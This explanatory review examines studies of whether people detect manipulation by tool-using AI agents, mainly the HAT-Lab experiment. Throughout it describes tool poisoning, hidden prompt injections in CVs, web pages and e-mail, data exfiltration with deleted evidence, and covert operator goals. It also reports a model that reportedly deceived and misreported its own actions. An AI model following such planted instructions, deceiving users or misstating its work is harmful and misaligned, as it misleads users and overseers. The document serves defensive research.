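# Can users detect subtle manipulation by helpful-seeming AI agents that use tools?

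## What counts as manipulation by an agent, and as detecting it?

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, that carries out a task in several steps. It calls outside programs, known as tools, and uses the results to choose its next step. Tools include search engines, mailboxes, code editors and price lookups. The user usually reads only the agent's final report, so an agent can do most of a job well and still give the user false information or pass on private data that the task never required.

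Manipulation is covert influence on a user's beliefs, choices or disclosures that serves an aim the user does not know of and would not accept. Most security research on agents has focused on whether an attacker can take one over. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied the user instead. They use the term "agent-mediated deception" for attacks in which an outsider compromises an agent and the agent then deceives its own user. They argue that such attacks differ from phishing, in which a fraudster writes to the victim directly, because people have reason to doubt an unexpected e-mail, whereas someone who has delegated a task mostly wants to know whether it is done. This is plausible, but their experiment did not include a phishing condition for comparison.

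### From the request to the answer

Suppose a user asks an agent for the best way to get across town. The operator (the company that runs the agent) has already written standing instructions for the model, called a system prompt, and connected some tools. Each tool has a description, in ordinary language, of what it does and when to use it. Many agents receive these descriptions through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. The AI company Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024.

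The agent's software combines the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the user's request into one text, called the context, which the model processes as a whole. The model needs fares for the trip across town, so it writes a tool call, which contains the name of a tool and values such as the pick-up point and the destination. The tool runs, and the software adds its result to the context. The model then processes the enlarged context and either calls another tool, repeating the cycle, or writes its answer.

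| Step | What happens | What the user normally sees |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | The operator writes the system prompt and connects tools | Little; some programs list tool descriptions on a settings page |
| Request | The user types the task | Everything |
| Planning | The model selects a tool | At most a short status line |
| Tool call | The software sends values to the tool | Sometimes an approval box |
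| Result | The tool returns data, which enter the context | Usually nothing |
| Answer | The model writes its reply | Everything |

Even approval boxes show users less than they appear to. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested seven programs that connect models to MCP tools, and report in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* that users typically do not see full tool descriptions while the agent is working. Claude Desktop and Cline, two of the programs with approval boxes, display every value in a call, but users have to scroll sideways to read the long ones. Huang and colleagues also expect people who face many such boxes to start approving them out of habit. This is a reasonable assumption, but they tested only the software, not its users.

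The middle rows of the table matter for security because the model receives both instructions and data as text, and nothing in that text reliably marks which sentences come from the user and which from a stranger. An attacker can exploit this through indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or a job applicant's CV, so that the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Tool poisoning is tampering with a tool's description or output so that an agent using the tool misleads or harms its user. Huang and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for malicious instructions in a tool's description and other metadata, and class it as a form of indirect prompt injection.

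### A false fare comparison

Li and colleagues had 303 people work with compromised agents on a platform called HAT-Lab. One of its nine scenarios shows tool poisoning in its simplest form. An agent called TripAgent compares transport options, and one of its tools belongs to a ride service named QuickRide. The researchers planted an instruction in that tool's description to add $10 to the fare of a competitor, MetroHail. The model reads this instruction along with the legitimate parts of the description and follows it like any other rule of the task. The user sees a tidy comparison in which MetroHail's fare is $10 too high.

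Some invented fares show the effect. Suppose that MetroHail really charges $24 for the trip and QuickRide $29. The agent lists MetroHail at $34 and QuickRide at $29, and recommends QuickRide as the cheaper of the two. The recommendation follows correctly from the figures on display. A user who reads closely and checks the subtraction will find nothing wrong, and will pay $5 more than necessary. (The trick reverses the ranking only where MetroHail is cheaper by less than $10. With a larger gap MetroHail still comes out ahead, and the user is left with a false price but the right choice.)

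To find out, the user would have to look outside the answer. The most practical check is to open MetroHail's own app and request a fare for the same trip at the same time. Even this may be inconclusive, because fares can change from one minute to the next and a $10 difference could be mistaken for surge pricing. A log of the raw tool results, if the program offers one, would show whether the agent had received $24 and displayed $34. The QuickRide tool's description would reveal the cause, but a user has little reason to suspect one company's tool when the wrong price is for another company's ride. Asking the agent to check again may not help, because the planted instruction is still in its context.

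All of this takes time, and the user went to an agent to avoid comparing fares by hand. An output's verification cost is the time and effort needed to check it against an independent source. Here, checking takes nearly as much time and effort as doing the whole task without the agent.

### Where the manipulation comes from

TripAgent is a case of tampering by an outsider, someone who is neither the user nor the operator. Outsiders may also tamper with an agent to obtain data, as in an attack pattern that Microsoft has published for security teams. A finance department connects its agent to a third-party tool that validates bank details on invoices. An update to the tool changes the long description that the agent reads, but not the name or summary shown to users. When an analyst later asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent gathers unpaid invoices unrelated to the question and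 sends them out with the tool call. The analyst still gets a plausible answer. Microsoft names no affected organisation, so the case is best read as a composite. A suspicious TripAgent user could check the false fare on the screen, but the analyst's answer may be accurate, and comparing it with another source would not reveal that the invoices had been sent.

The source may instead be the operator, who writes the system prompt and can use it to give the agent an aim that the user never learns of, since users rarely see the prompt. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments at Google DeepMind that used this arrangement. Participants talked about public policy, finance or health with a chatbot that had no tools and had been given a covert goal in its system prompt. In one condition the chatbot was also instructed to use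 particular manipulative tactics. In another it was instructed to pursue the goal without inventing misinformation or deceiving anyone. An operator's agent could also work in this second way, by choosing which true facts to present and which to leave out, and a user who checked every sentence would find them all correct.

Finally, a model may manipulate people without anyone having asked it to. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways this can happen. Models learn from human writing, which contains a good deal of manipulation, and may imitate it. Developers also train systems on signs of human approval, such as ratings or clicks, and influencing the person who gives the approval can be an effective way to get more of it. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after internal safety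 tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. In those tests, the model reportedly showed more deception than its predecessor and at times failed to disclose accurately what it had or had not done.

An "aim" is hard to define when no person has one. Carroll and colleagues treat a behaviour as intended if the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. This definition separates systematic patterns from chance outputs and requires no claim about the system's inner life. They add that researchers have not agreed on how to test for intent. A model's false account of its own work misleads the user with or without intent, but it is often unclear whether it counts as manipulation in the full sense.

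These origins can produce identical screens. MetroHail might appear at $34 because a competitor altered a tool description, because the operator has a commercial arrangement with QuickRide, or because training happened to reward the model for steering people towards certain bookings. The remedy is to disconnect the tool in the first case, leave the operator in the second, and stop using the model in the third.

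### Error and persuasion

An out-of-date price feed could also list MetroHail at $34. The user would lose the same $5, but no hidden aim would have caused the mistake. The user cannot distinguish this error from manipulation on the basis of a single request. Many requests might show a pattern, since ordinary errors tend to affect both services while the planted instruction raises only MetroHail's price. But a fault that affected only MetroHail would look exactly like tampering.

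One HAT-Lab scenario is a borderline case. An agent books a medical appointment, then a flight, and copies a detail about the user's heart surgery into the flight booking. Li and colleagues count this as an attack, but attribute it to poor separation between the two tasks. The leak harms the user's privacy, but under a definition of manipulation that requires an aim, it is an error, and someone who reported it as a malfunction would be right.

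Akbulut and colleagues define persuasion as any influence directed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour, and manipulation as the harmful part of it that works by circumventing the person's capacity to reason. They treat deception, the deliberate causing of false beliefs, as a special case of manipulation. Rational persuasion, by contrast, has transparent goals and relies on evidence that the person can examine. For example, if the agent disclosed that QuickRide pays for its place in the comparison, and then argued that QuickRide's drivers arrive sooner, the user could weigh the argument and discount it for the payment. Akbulut and colleagues also set aside coercion, which forcibly restricts someone's options, and nudging, which changes how the options are arranged.

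Researchers disagree on whether manipulation must be covert. Carroll and colleagues treat covertness as one of four features that a definition might include, along with incentives, intent and harm, and as one way to tell manipulation from persuasion. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines manipulation more loosely, as something that often operates covertly but may also work through emotional and cognitive vulnerabilities. Under that definition, an agent that openly made a user feel guilty about cancelling a subscription would be manipulating them. Covert manipulation is harder to detect, because a user under open pressure at least knows the pressure is there.

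Manipulation also does not have to succeed. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm, which arises whenever someone tries to subvert a person's reasoning, from outcome harm, which arises only if the attempt works and leaves the person worse off. A TripAgent user who would have chosen QuickRide regardless of price suffers only process harm. By contrast, the European Union's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Studies of detection have good reason to count failed attempts, because otherwise they would exclude every user who saw through an attack.

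### Four stages of detection

"Detecting" the false fare could mean several things. The user may have sensed that something was off, perhaps because $34 seemed high for a short ride. They may have identified the problem, that MetroHail's real fare is lower. They may have traced the false fare to the QuickRide tool rather than to MetroHail, the agent or the operator. Or they may have acted, by booking the other service, disconnecting the tool or warning someone.

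Experiments mostly measure the early stages. Li and colleagues asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. The resulting noticing rate is generous because it includes people who felt vaguely uneasy or disliked something unrelated to the attack. To count toward the identification rate, a participant also had to describe the underlying attack mechanism correctly. This standard is demanding, and it combines two of the stages. Someone who wrote that MetroHail's price was wrong would have identified the problem without locating its source, and it is unclear from the published definition how the researchers would have scored that answer.

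Only the last stage protects people, and it does not strictly depend on the others. A user who always compares fares before booking will avoid the overcharge without ever suspecting an attack, while another may feel uneasy and click "book" anyway. The "awareness-action gap" that Li and colleagues describe is different. Their participants rated certain attacks as severe but seldom noticed them during the task. In the cover-letter questionnaire they publish as an example, the severity question comes after the question about noticing and discloses the tampering. The gap they report is therefore between judging a danger in hindsight and spotting it at the time. The ratings don't measure what people do once they become suspicious.

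### Hits, false alarms and d′

To measure how well people detect manipulation, researchers need to count both hits, where people report manipulation that is present, and false alarms, where the same people report manipulation that is absent. A noticing rate alone can't separate skill from general suspicion, because someone who calls every answer suspicious will catch every attack.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people tell two kinds of event apart, combines the two rates into a measure of sensitivity:

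d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the center. It converts 50% to 0, 25% to about −0.67, 20% to about −0.84 and 2% to about −2.05. When the hit rate equals the false alarm rate, d′ is zero, and the person's reports give no indication of whether manipulation took place. The formula makes the simplifying assumption that suspicion follows bell curves of equal width in tampered and untampered tasks.

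Suppose that users report a problem in 25% of manipulated tasks. If they also report one in 20% of clean tasks, d′ is −0.67 − (−0.84), or about 0.17, and they can barely tell manipulated tasks from clean ones. If they report one in only 2% of clean tasks, d′ is −0.67 − (−2.05), or about 1.38, which is a substantial ability to discriminate, even though they still miss three-quarters of the manipulated tasks. The table adds a third, more suspicious group and shows what each group would report over 10,000 tasks, 100 of them manipulated. All the rates are hypothetical.

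| Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | Correct reports | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | 0.17 | 25 | 1,980 |
| 25% | 2% | 1.38 | 25 | 198 |
| 60% | 53% | 0.18 | 60 | 5,247 |

The group in the bottom row catches more than twice as many attacks as the group in the top row, but its sensitivity is almost the same. Its members are just more willing to complain. A warning that made everyone more nervous could have this effect, and it would look like an improvement in a study that counted only hits. The middle row shows that when manipulation is rare, even users who discriminate fairly well raise about eight false alarms for every correct report. An operator may stop reading those reports.

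The wording of the question can raise both the hit rate and the false alarm rate. Carroll and colleagues warn that asking people whether a system influenced them may predispose them to answer yes (acquiescence bias). Researchers can account for this by asking the same question of people whose agent has not been tampered with and comparing the answers. Li and colleagues describe no such group in the HAT-Lab experiment, so its noticing rates cannot be compared with a false alarm rate or used to calculate d′.

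## How often do people notice that an agent has been turned against them?

In the HAT-Lab experiment, people working with a compromised agent reported something unusual in 8.6% of task attempts and correctly explained what was wrong in 2.7%. These two figures make up much of the direct evidence, because nobody else appears to have tested users on such a wide range of compromised agents. Both figures depend heavily on how the researchers ran and scored the experiment.

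### Nine tasks, nine attacks

Li and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. They excluded 26 of the 329 participants: nine who finished the 40-minute study in under 20 minutes, seven who did not follow instructions (by using the wrong agent, for example) and ten who gave nonsensical or copied survey answers. The remaining 303 were younger, better educated and more used to AI than the general public. Seventy percent were under 35, 89% had a university degree, and about half used language models every day.

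Participants first answered a survey about their attitudes to AI and watched a tutorial that encouraged them to concentrate on their tasks. They then had 20 to 25 minutes to complete three scenarios. Each scenario gave them a role and a goal, such as choosing the best candidate as a hiring manager, and an agent to help. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and actually did the work. Participants could chat with them, open the CVs and code files, and use a working imitation of a webmail program. Every scenario contained an attack, which the researchers did not mention beforehand.

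| Agent | Task | What the attack did |
|---|---|---|
| CoverLetterAgent | Write cover letters | Invisible text in a job advertisement made the agent spell "University" as "Universität" |
| HR-Agent | Choose the best candidate from CVs | An invisible layer in one CV made the agent overstate that candidate's qualifications |
| DoctorAgent | Write a medical report | Hidden text in a depression questionnaire made the agent report a dangerously high score |
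| CodeEvalAgent | Assess a job applicant's code | A comment in the code skewed the agent's judgment of its quality and security |
| WebSearchAgent | Answer a question with sources | A web page made the agent switch off its search tool and invent citations |
| CodeRepoAgent | Suggest a software package | A planted guide made the agent recommend a malicious package with a look-alike name |
| SecretaryAgent | Book a medical appointment and a flight | The agent copied the user's heart surgery into the flight booking |
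| MailAgent | Review and answer e-mail | An e-mail made the agent send out personal data and delete the evidence |
| TripAgent | Compare transport options | A tool description made the agent add $10 to a competitor's fare |

Before the study, Li and colleagues tried each attack ten times on each of six models. With GPT-4o, the attacks worked in 98.9% of runs, which is consistent with 89 out of 90. The researchers do not report a success rate for the participants' sessions, where people worded their own requests, but it was probably also high.

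Some attacks left more for a user to see than others. The word "Universität" appeared in the middle of an English letter. DoctorAgent's questionnaire was the PHQ-9, whose score is the sum of nine answers, so anyone with the form could have checked the total. MailAgent, however, deleted both the attacker's e-mail and its own reply.

Every participant was also shown one of three warnings about the agents: a disclaimer at the start, a small reminder beside each answer, or a pop-up alert when an output looked suspicious. The 8.6% and 2.7% figures come from the disclaimer group. That group is the closest the study comes to ordinary use, since no group went without a warning and only 24% of users noticed the disclaimer.

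### Attempts and people

Li and colleagues write in their abstract that 8.6% of participants perceived the attacks, but the figure appears to be a share of attempts rather than people. Their results tables place 183 participants in the disclaimer group, and no whole number of them comes to 8.6% (15 would be 8.2% and 16 would be 8.7%). With three scenarios each, they made 549 attempts, and 47 out of 549 is 8.6%. The other published rates also match whole numbers of attempts.

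| Warning | People | Attempts | Published noticing rate | Attempts that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer at the start | 183 | 549 | 8.6% | 47 |
| Reminder beside each answer | 60 | 180 | 20.0% | 36 |
| Pop-up alert | 60 | 180 | 25.0% | 45 |
| All participants | 303 | 909 | 14.1% | 128 |

Li and colleagues also publish separate rates for technical professionals and everyone else, which allow a further check. In the disclaimer group these rates fit 14 of 207 attempts and 33 of 342, and the two counts again add up to 47. The identification rate of 2.7% fits 15 of 549. On these counts, participants could explain the attack in about a third of the cases where they noticed anything. (In a few places the authors label the 2.7% a perception rate, which makes noticing look rarer than it was.)

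The results are less bleak when counted by person rather than by attack. Of the 303 participants, 85 (28%) noticed at least one attack under one warning or another. There is no such figure for the disclaimer group alone, but its 47 reports must have come from between 16 and 47 people, since each person could make at most three. Between 9% and 26% of that group therefore noticed at least one attack. So although people missed more than nine attacks in ten, it would be wrong to conclude that more than nine in ten people missed every attack.

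The 8.6% figure is fairly precise for this sample. If the attempts were independent, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 6.5% to 11%, but the true margin is probably a little wider because each person contributed three attempts. Rates for single scenarios are much less precise. The disclaimer group had about 60 people per scenario, so one person more or less changes a rate by well over a percentage point.

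Participants rated the medical scenario the most serious of the nine, at 4.33 on a five-point scale, but they noticed something in only 7.3% of attempts, which would be four or five people. Across all nine scenarios, Li and colleagues find the opposite trend, with people noticing the attacks they considered severe somewhat more often. The study had too few participants to explain this exception.

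Participants had expected to do much better. In the opening survey, 75.9% said they often or always double-check AI output, and 75.3% were very or extremely confident that they could spot problems.

### Weak points in the study

The noticing rate is hard to interpret without a control group. Li and colleagues ran their scenarios without attacks, but only to check that the six models gave similar answers. If participants had called clean answers unusual 1% of the time, their d′, a measure of how well they could tell tampered answers from clean ones, would be about 0.96, which is moderate. If they had done so 6% of the time, it would be about 0.19, which is close to guessing.

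Participants may have noticed something partly because of general unease. Under the disclaimer, they noticed something in 6.3% of attempts with CoverLetterAgent, whose attack left a German spelling on the page, and in 9.3% of attempts with MailAgent, whose attack erased its traces. If they were responding to visible evidence, they should have done better with the cover letters. However, the difference is only one or two people, and some MailAgent users may have seen messages disappear.

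The identification rate is less affected by this problem, since a person is unlikely to describe an attack correctly by luck. However, the authors publish neither detailed scoring rules nor any measure of agreement between the people who scored the answers. They also do not say how many of the 47 reports were "unsure" and how many were "yes".

The questionnaire may have raised both rates. Each scenario had its own form, and the published example ends by disclosing the manipulation. A participant who had read one such disclosure had good reason to suspect the other two agents. The description of the procedure implies that participants filled in all three forms at the end, in which case they answered the later ones from memory and with a strong hint. If they instead filled in each form straight after its task, they began the next task forewarned. Rates from the first form alone would avoid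 this problem, but Li and colleagues do not report them.

The low stakes probably also pushed the detection rates down. Participants had no personal stake in the fares, patients or job applicants. They earned €9 an hour, and the authors mention no bonus for getting a task right. Someone choosing their own colleague or paying for their own taxi might check more carefully. But people who use an agent at work are often busy and also handling someone else's affairs, so the results are still relevant.

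The published group sizes also conflict. In their methods section, Li and colleagues describe random assignment to three balanced groups of 101, 103 and 99 people, but their results tables list groups of 183, 60 and 60. Both sets add up to 303, but the published rates fit only the second, because neither 20.0% nor 25.0% corresponds to a whole number of attempts in groups of 103 and 99. Random assignment to balanced groups would almost never produce such uneven sizes. The researchers may have run the disclaimer group separately or added to it later, but they don't explain the difference. The discrepancy weakens comparisons between warnings more than it weakens the 8.6% figure.

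The descriptions of how scenarios were assigned also conflict. The researchers grouped the scenarios into three fixed blocks. According to the main text, each participant received one block at random, but according to an appendix, the block with DoctorAgent and the two code agents went to people with relevant backgrounds. Only 24 participants worked in healthcare, so if each block went to a similar number of people, most of those who judged the medical report did not work in healthcare. There are also smaller errors. For example, the p-value for one difference between people who noticed attacks and people who did not is .045 in the text but .054 in the table, which is above the usual threshold for significance.

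GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, is now an old model. Newer models may resist some of these attacks, so users would face them less often, but people would be no better at spotting the attacks that got through. Li and colleagues argue that their findings reflect human psychology rather than one model's quirks, because the six models behaved alike on tasks without attacks. This is reasonable evidence about the models, but participants used only GPT-4o, and a more capable model might write answers that are harder to fault.

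Li and colleagues measured only what people noticed. Several tasks ended in a decision, such as which candidate to hire or which ride to take, and the platform logged every session, but the researchers do not report how many participants made the choice the attacker wanted.

### Suspicion and delegation

Li and colleagues explain why people missed so much by again contrasting agents with phishing. Someone who receives an unsolicited e-mail acts as a gatekeeper and checks whether it is safe, while someone using an agent acts as a manager and checks whether the task is done. The manager does read the result, but to check whether it meets the request, and a result with a false fare or an inflated CV still does.

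The falsehood also comes from an agent the user chose, in reply to the user's own question, so many of the signs people learn to look for in phishing, such as an unfamiliar sender or an unexpected request, are missing.

Some participants' comments support this account. An IT professional had missed the alerts because of being "more focused on solving problems". A student checked the first few results and, finding them correct, trusted the rest. The researchers sorted such comments into six habits of thought:

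- concentrating on the task to the exclusion of everything else
- checking only part of the output
- overlooking risks because the agent is useful
- taking a warning as a sign of a trustworthy system
- assuming that an agent that performs well is also safe
- growing less careful after good experiences

They suggest that these habits build on one another, so that people who find the agent useful check it less and eventually rely on it completely. The evidence for this sequence is thin, because the quoted comments come from several people and a session of 20 to 25 minutes is too short to show one person going through it.

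The other half of the contrast, that people are naturally wary of unsolicited e-mail, holds only for some e-mail. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), one group of participants judged phishing messages from the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, and another judged messages that a language model had tailored to their targets using public social media posts. The two groups had similar knowledge of phishing. Participants found the tailored messages less suspicious and rated them more realistic on average (4.17 against 3.77). If strangers can write e-mail that arouses little suspicion, an attacker may gain less by working through an agent than Li and colleagues suppose.

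A direct test would give all participants the same falsehood from different sources. Half could receive the inflated MetroHail fare in an e-mail from a stranger, and the other half from an agent they had asked to compare prices.

### When people know they are supposed to check

No other team appears to have repeated the HAT-Lab experiment, although its platform is designed for reuse. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a second test with compromised agents. Its 80 volunteers reviewed an agent's proposed actions instead of delegating tasks to it. They approved or refused 12 actions, half of which were malicious.

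It can be difficult to notice that an agent has been turned against its user. Suppose a user has an agent check supplier invoices and tells it to send the outside auditor only the totals. An instruction planted in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks for permission to send it to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, the agent is allowed to send files, and the file name is unremarkable. The request violates the user's instructions only because the agent put the raw rows in the file several steps earlier.

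Twenty of the volunteers saw a conventional approval prompt with a short description of the next action. They approved 66 of 120 unsafe actions (55%) and refused 10 of 120 harmless ones (8.3%). Their hit rate was therefore 45% and their d′ about 1.26, so they could distinguish unsafe actions from harmless ones fairly well despite approving more than half of the unsafe ones.

The contrast between suspicion and delegation would predict the gap between 45% and HAT-Lab's 8.6%, because Hossain and colleagues asked everyone to approve or refuse the agent's actions. But the experiments differ in too many other ways to attribute the whole gap to suspicion. The volunteers made a dozen decisions in quick succession, and half the actions were malicious, so they soon had grounds for suspicion. They also only had to refuse an action, not say what was wrong with it. Unlike HAT-Lab, Hossain and colleagues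 measured the false alarm rate and recorded what people actually decided. Their experiment was small and they did not preregister their analysis, so the exact percentages deserve less weight than the general pattern.

People may also do better when they watch an agent than when they use a manipulative website themselves. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) describes an experiment in which 22 people did some tasks alone and, for others, watched recordings of Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses websites on a person's behalf. The sites contained dark patterns, which are designs that steer users towards choices they would not otherwise make, and the researchers did not tell participants that they were studying these designs. Participants could let a recording play, which counted as approval, or skip ahead to show disagreement. Hossain and colleagues summarise the result as mixed, because overseeing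 an agent helped people avoid the manipulation but also narrowed their attention and added to their mental load. However, the manipulation came from the websites, not from an agent reporting falsely to its own user.

Even without an attacker, people often accept faulty work from an agent. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people who knew Python each completed six tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning it broke a stated requirement but passed the automatic checks. Participants were told that these checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%) and recognised four more but could not repair them.

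This repair rate is well above HAT-Lab's noticing rate, even though repairing a defect is harder than noticing one. Checking the code was easy, since one screen showed participants the requirements, the code and a panel for running it. In HAT-Lab's TripAgent scenario, the agent's answer did not include the true fare. Participants in the coding study could also expect mistakes, especially after the first three tasks, when the researchers showed them how their solutions had performed. They fixed 28% of the defects before this feedback and 51% after it. Practice may explain part of the improvement, but so may knowing that something could be wrong. HAT-Lab's participants could also learn this from its questionnaires.

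Dissanayake and colleagues then traced where the checking failed. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required checks. In 23 cases, however, they did only generic things, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to review its own code. In a billing task, the agent's code ignored refunds, and rerunning the supplied example would never have revealed this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the defect, because the balance should have come to zero. Participants produced this kind of evidence in 35 cases, but in five of those they failed to see what it meant.

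Participants rarely knew they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where a defect remained (79%), the participant rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five. Feedback on the first three tasks did not noticeably change this. Time spent was a better guide than confidence to whether they had caught the defect, as they averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The study included tasks with correct code, but Dissanayake and colleagues do not report a false alarm rate for them, so it is unclear how much of the extra success came with needless suspicion of correct code.

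The results also varied widely between tasks. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the billing task and 8% in another, a difference the researchers had not expected from their pilot sessions. HAT-Lab's 8.6% is an average over nine attacks its designers chose, and a different nine could have produced a very different figure.

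## Do people notice false information and misleading explanations?

When HAT-Lab's medical agent reported a false depression score, few participants noticed anything unusual. This does not show whether they believed the score, because users can doubt an answer without suspecting the assistant that gave it. A TripAgent user, for example, might decide that $34 is only a rough estimate and still trust the assistant.

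Each of these can occur without the others. Someone who knows MetroHail's real fare will not believe the false one but may still trust the agent, so people who do not suspect an agent have not necessarily been misled.

Few experiments measure all three. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) measured belief. *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Pierri and colleagues, 2026) measured the correctness of people's answers and their confidence, and inferred suspicion from their behavior. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) measured all three, but asked about suspicion only at the end. These experiments tested AI feedback and chat assistants, not agents that carry out a task in several steps, so they are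 evidence about how people read an agent's answer, not how they supervise its work.

### Explanations for false claims

Danry and colleagues tested whether a false verdict misleads people more when it comes with reasons. Their main sample was 589 Americans from Prolific, who each rated 20 news headlines. (The published tables also cover 610 people who rated trivia statements, although the article's account of recruitment mentions only the 589.)

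Participants rated each statement from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), saw feedback from an AI system, and could then revise their rating. Some people, chosen at random, saw only a verdict, such as "This is false", while others also saw an explanation from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Everyone received a mixture of honest and deceptive feedback. A deceptive explanation gave reasons to believe that a true statement was false or that a false one was true.

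The regression tables in the article's appendix give these average ratings for headlines after feedback:

| Feedback | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Honest verdict | 1.68 | 3.62 |
| Honest verdict with explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 |
| Deceptive verdict | 2.39 | 2.61 |
| Deceptive verdict with explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 |

After honest feedback, people rated true headlines about two points more believable than false ones. A deceptive verdict almost eliminated that difference, and after a deceptive explanation, people rated false headlines slightly more believable than true ones. Danry and colleagues also found that ratings were 14 percentage points less accurate after deceptive explanations than before any feedback.

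Most of the damage came from the verdict. On its own it raised ratings of false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered ratings of true ones by 1.01, and the explanation added about a quarter of a point in each case. (The article's text gives larger effects for true headlines, 1.72 and 0.72, but these are interaction terms, which have to be combined with the other coefficients.)

Even with an explanation, the average belief rating for false headlines stayed below 3, the midpoint of the scale. The typical participant became less sure that these headlines were false but did not come to believe them. For true headlines, however, deceptive feedback moved the average rating from above the midpoint to below it, so on average participants went from believing them to disbelieving them.

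Danry and colleagues conclude that deceptive explanations are more persuasive than honest ones because they moved headline ratings by an average of 0.68 points, compared with 0.39 for honest ones. They suggest that novelty and emotion may be responsible, as with fake news. A simpler possibility is that people already leaned towards the truth, so honest explanations mostly confirmed what they thought and could change their ratings less than deceptive explanations, which contradicted them.

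Deceptive explanations for false headlines were slightly less persuasive when their logic was invalid. An explanation is logically valid if its claims would prove the verdict if they were true. For a headline about a city banning cars from its centre, "This is true because the council has banned all cars there" is valid even if the council has not banned them. "This is true because traffic causes pollution" is invalid, although traffic does cause pollution. False headlines received an average rating of about 2.35 after an invalid deceptive explanation, compared with 2.58 after a valid one. The rating after a deceptive verdict with no explanation was 2.39, so invalid logic seems to have removed the effect of the explanation but not of the verdict. The relevant regression term is significant (p = .02), but validity made no reliable difference for true headlines or for trivia, so this is only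 modest evidence that people can spot a bad argument.

Participants' reasoning scores made no significant difference to how much deceptive feedback swayed them, with or without an explanation. The scores came from three questions on the cognitive reflection test, which measures how well someone resists an intuitive but wrong answer. With so few questions, the study could have missed a small benefit from reasoning skill. People who said they knew more about a headline's topic were, if anything, slightly more likely to believe a false headline after a deceptive explanation.

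Danry and colleagues did not ask participants whether they suspected the system. Someone could move the slider from 1 to 2.5 while thinking the AI was probably wrong. Participants also had nothing to check the feedback against, so they believed it partly because they had no alternative.

### When the source is at hand

In a study by Møller and colleagues, 917 participants from the United States and Britain each answered nine questions, giving 8,253 answers in all. The questions came in three rounds of three, on the 2025 Louvre robbery, the history of the Olympics and the loss of the Titan submersible. In every round, the screen showed three YouTube videos that contained the answers, which gave participants an alternative source. The videos lasted under a minute for some participants and one to five minutes for others.

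One group had only the videos. The other two also had a chat assistant running on Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model that can process video. For the second group, the researchers set the assistant to answer correctly throughout. For the third group, it answered correctly in the first two rounds, then gave plausible false answers in the third round, with confident detail and references to real moments in the videos. About nine in ten of its answers in that round were wrong.

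These results are for the longer videos. The researchers counted someone as having watched the answer if that person played more than half of the passage containing it. Some accuracy figures come from adding or subtracting published differences.

| Measure | Videos only | Helpful assistant | Deceiving assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, having watched the answer | 86% | 93% | 81% |
| Correct, not having watched it | 50% | 85% | 17% |
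| Time saved in the last round | – | 37% | 24% |
| Confidence, out of 5 | about 4.5 | about 4.5 | about 4.5 |

The pattern was similar for short videos. People with the deceiving assistant were 9 percentage points less accurate than people with no assistant if they had seen the answer in the video, and 29 points less accurate if they had not.

People chose whether to watch, so the first two rows partly compare different kinds of people. For example, someone without an assistant who skips a video may already know the answer. Comparing whole groups avoids this problem because the researchers assigned people to them at random. Weighting the two rows by how often people watched gives an overall accuracy for long videos of roughly 76% with videos only, 88% with the helpful assistant and 40% with the deceiving one. The deceiving assistant's false answers lowered accuracy far more than the helpful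 assistant's correct answers raised it.

Participants were almost equally confident with and without an assistant, and slightly less confident if they had not watched the relevant passage. So those who relied on the deceiving assistant were wrong most of the time but about as confident as everyone else.

With the deceiving assistant, people used the assistant and nothing else for 40% of answers about short videos and 51% of answers about long ones. They asked it a question and then watched the right passage of the video for only 15.7% of answers about short videos and 13.8% about long ones. With the helpful assistant in the same round, they did this for 7.9% and 9.9%.

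The helpful group provides a baseline, which HAT-Lab lacked. When participants consulted the assistant first, they then opened a video for 29% of answers if the assistant was deceiving them (165 of 576) and 17% if it was not (94 of 553). If opening a video counts as reporting a problem, d′ is about 0.39. Participants reacted only weakly to the false answers, and much of their checking was routine.

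Completion times are consistent with this. With short videos, the helpful assistant saved people 15% of their time in the last round, while those with the deceptive one took 1.5% longer than people with no assistant. Møller and colleagues suggest that some participants grew suspicious and spent the extra time verifying. This is plausible, but the exit survey asked only how informative and reliable the assistant had been, not whether participants thought it was misleading them. Some may also have returned to a video because an answer was confusing.

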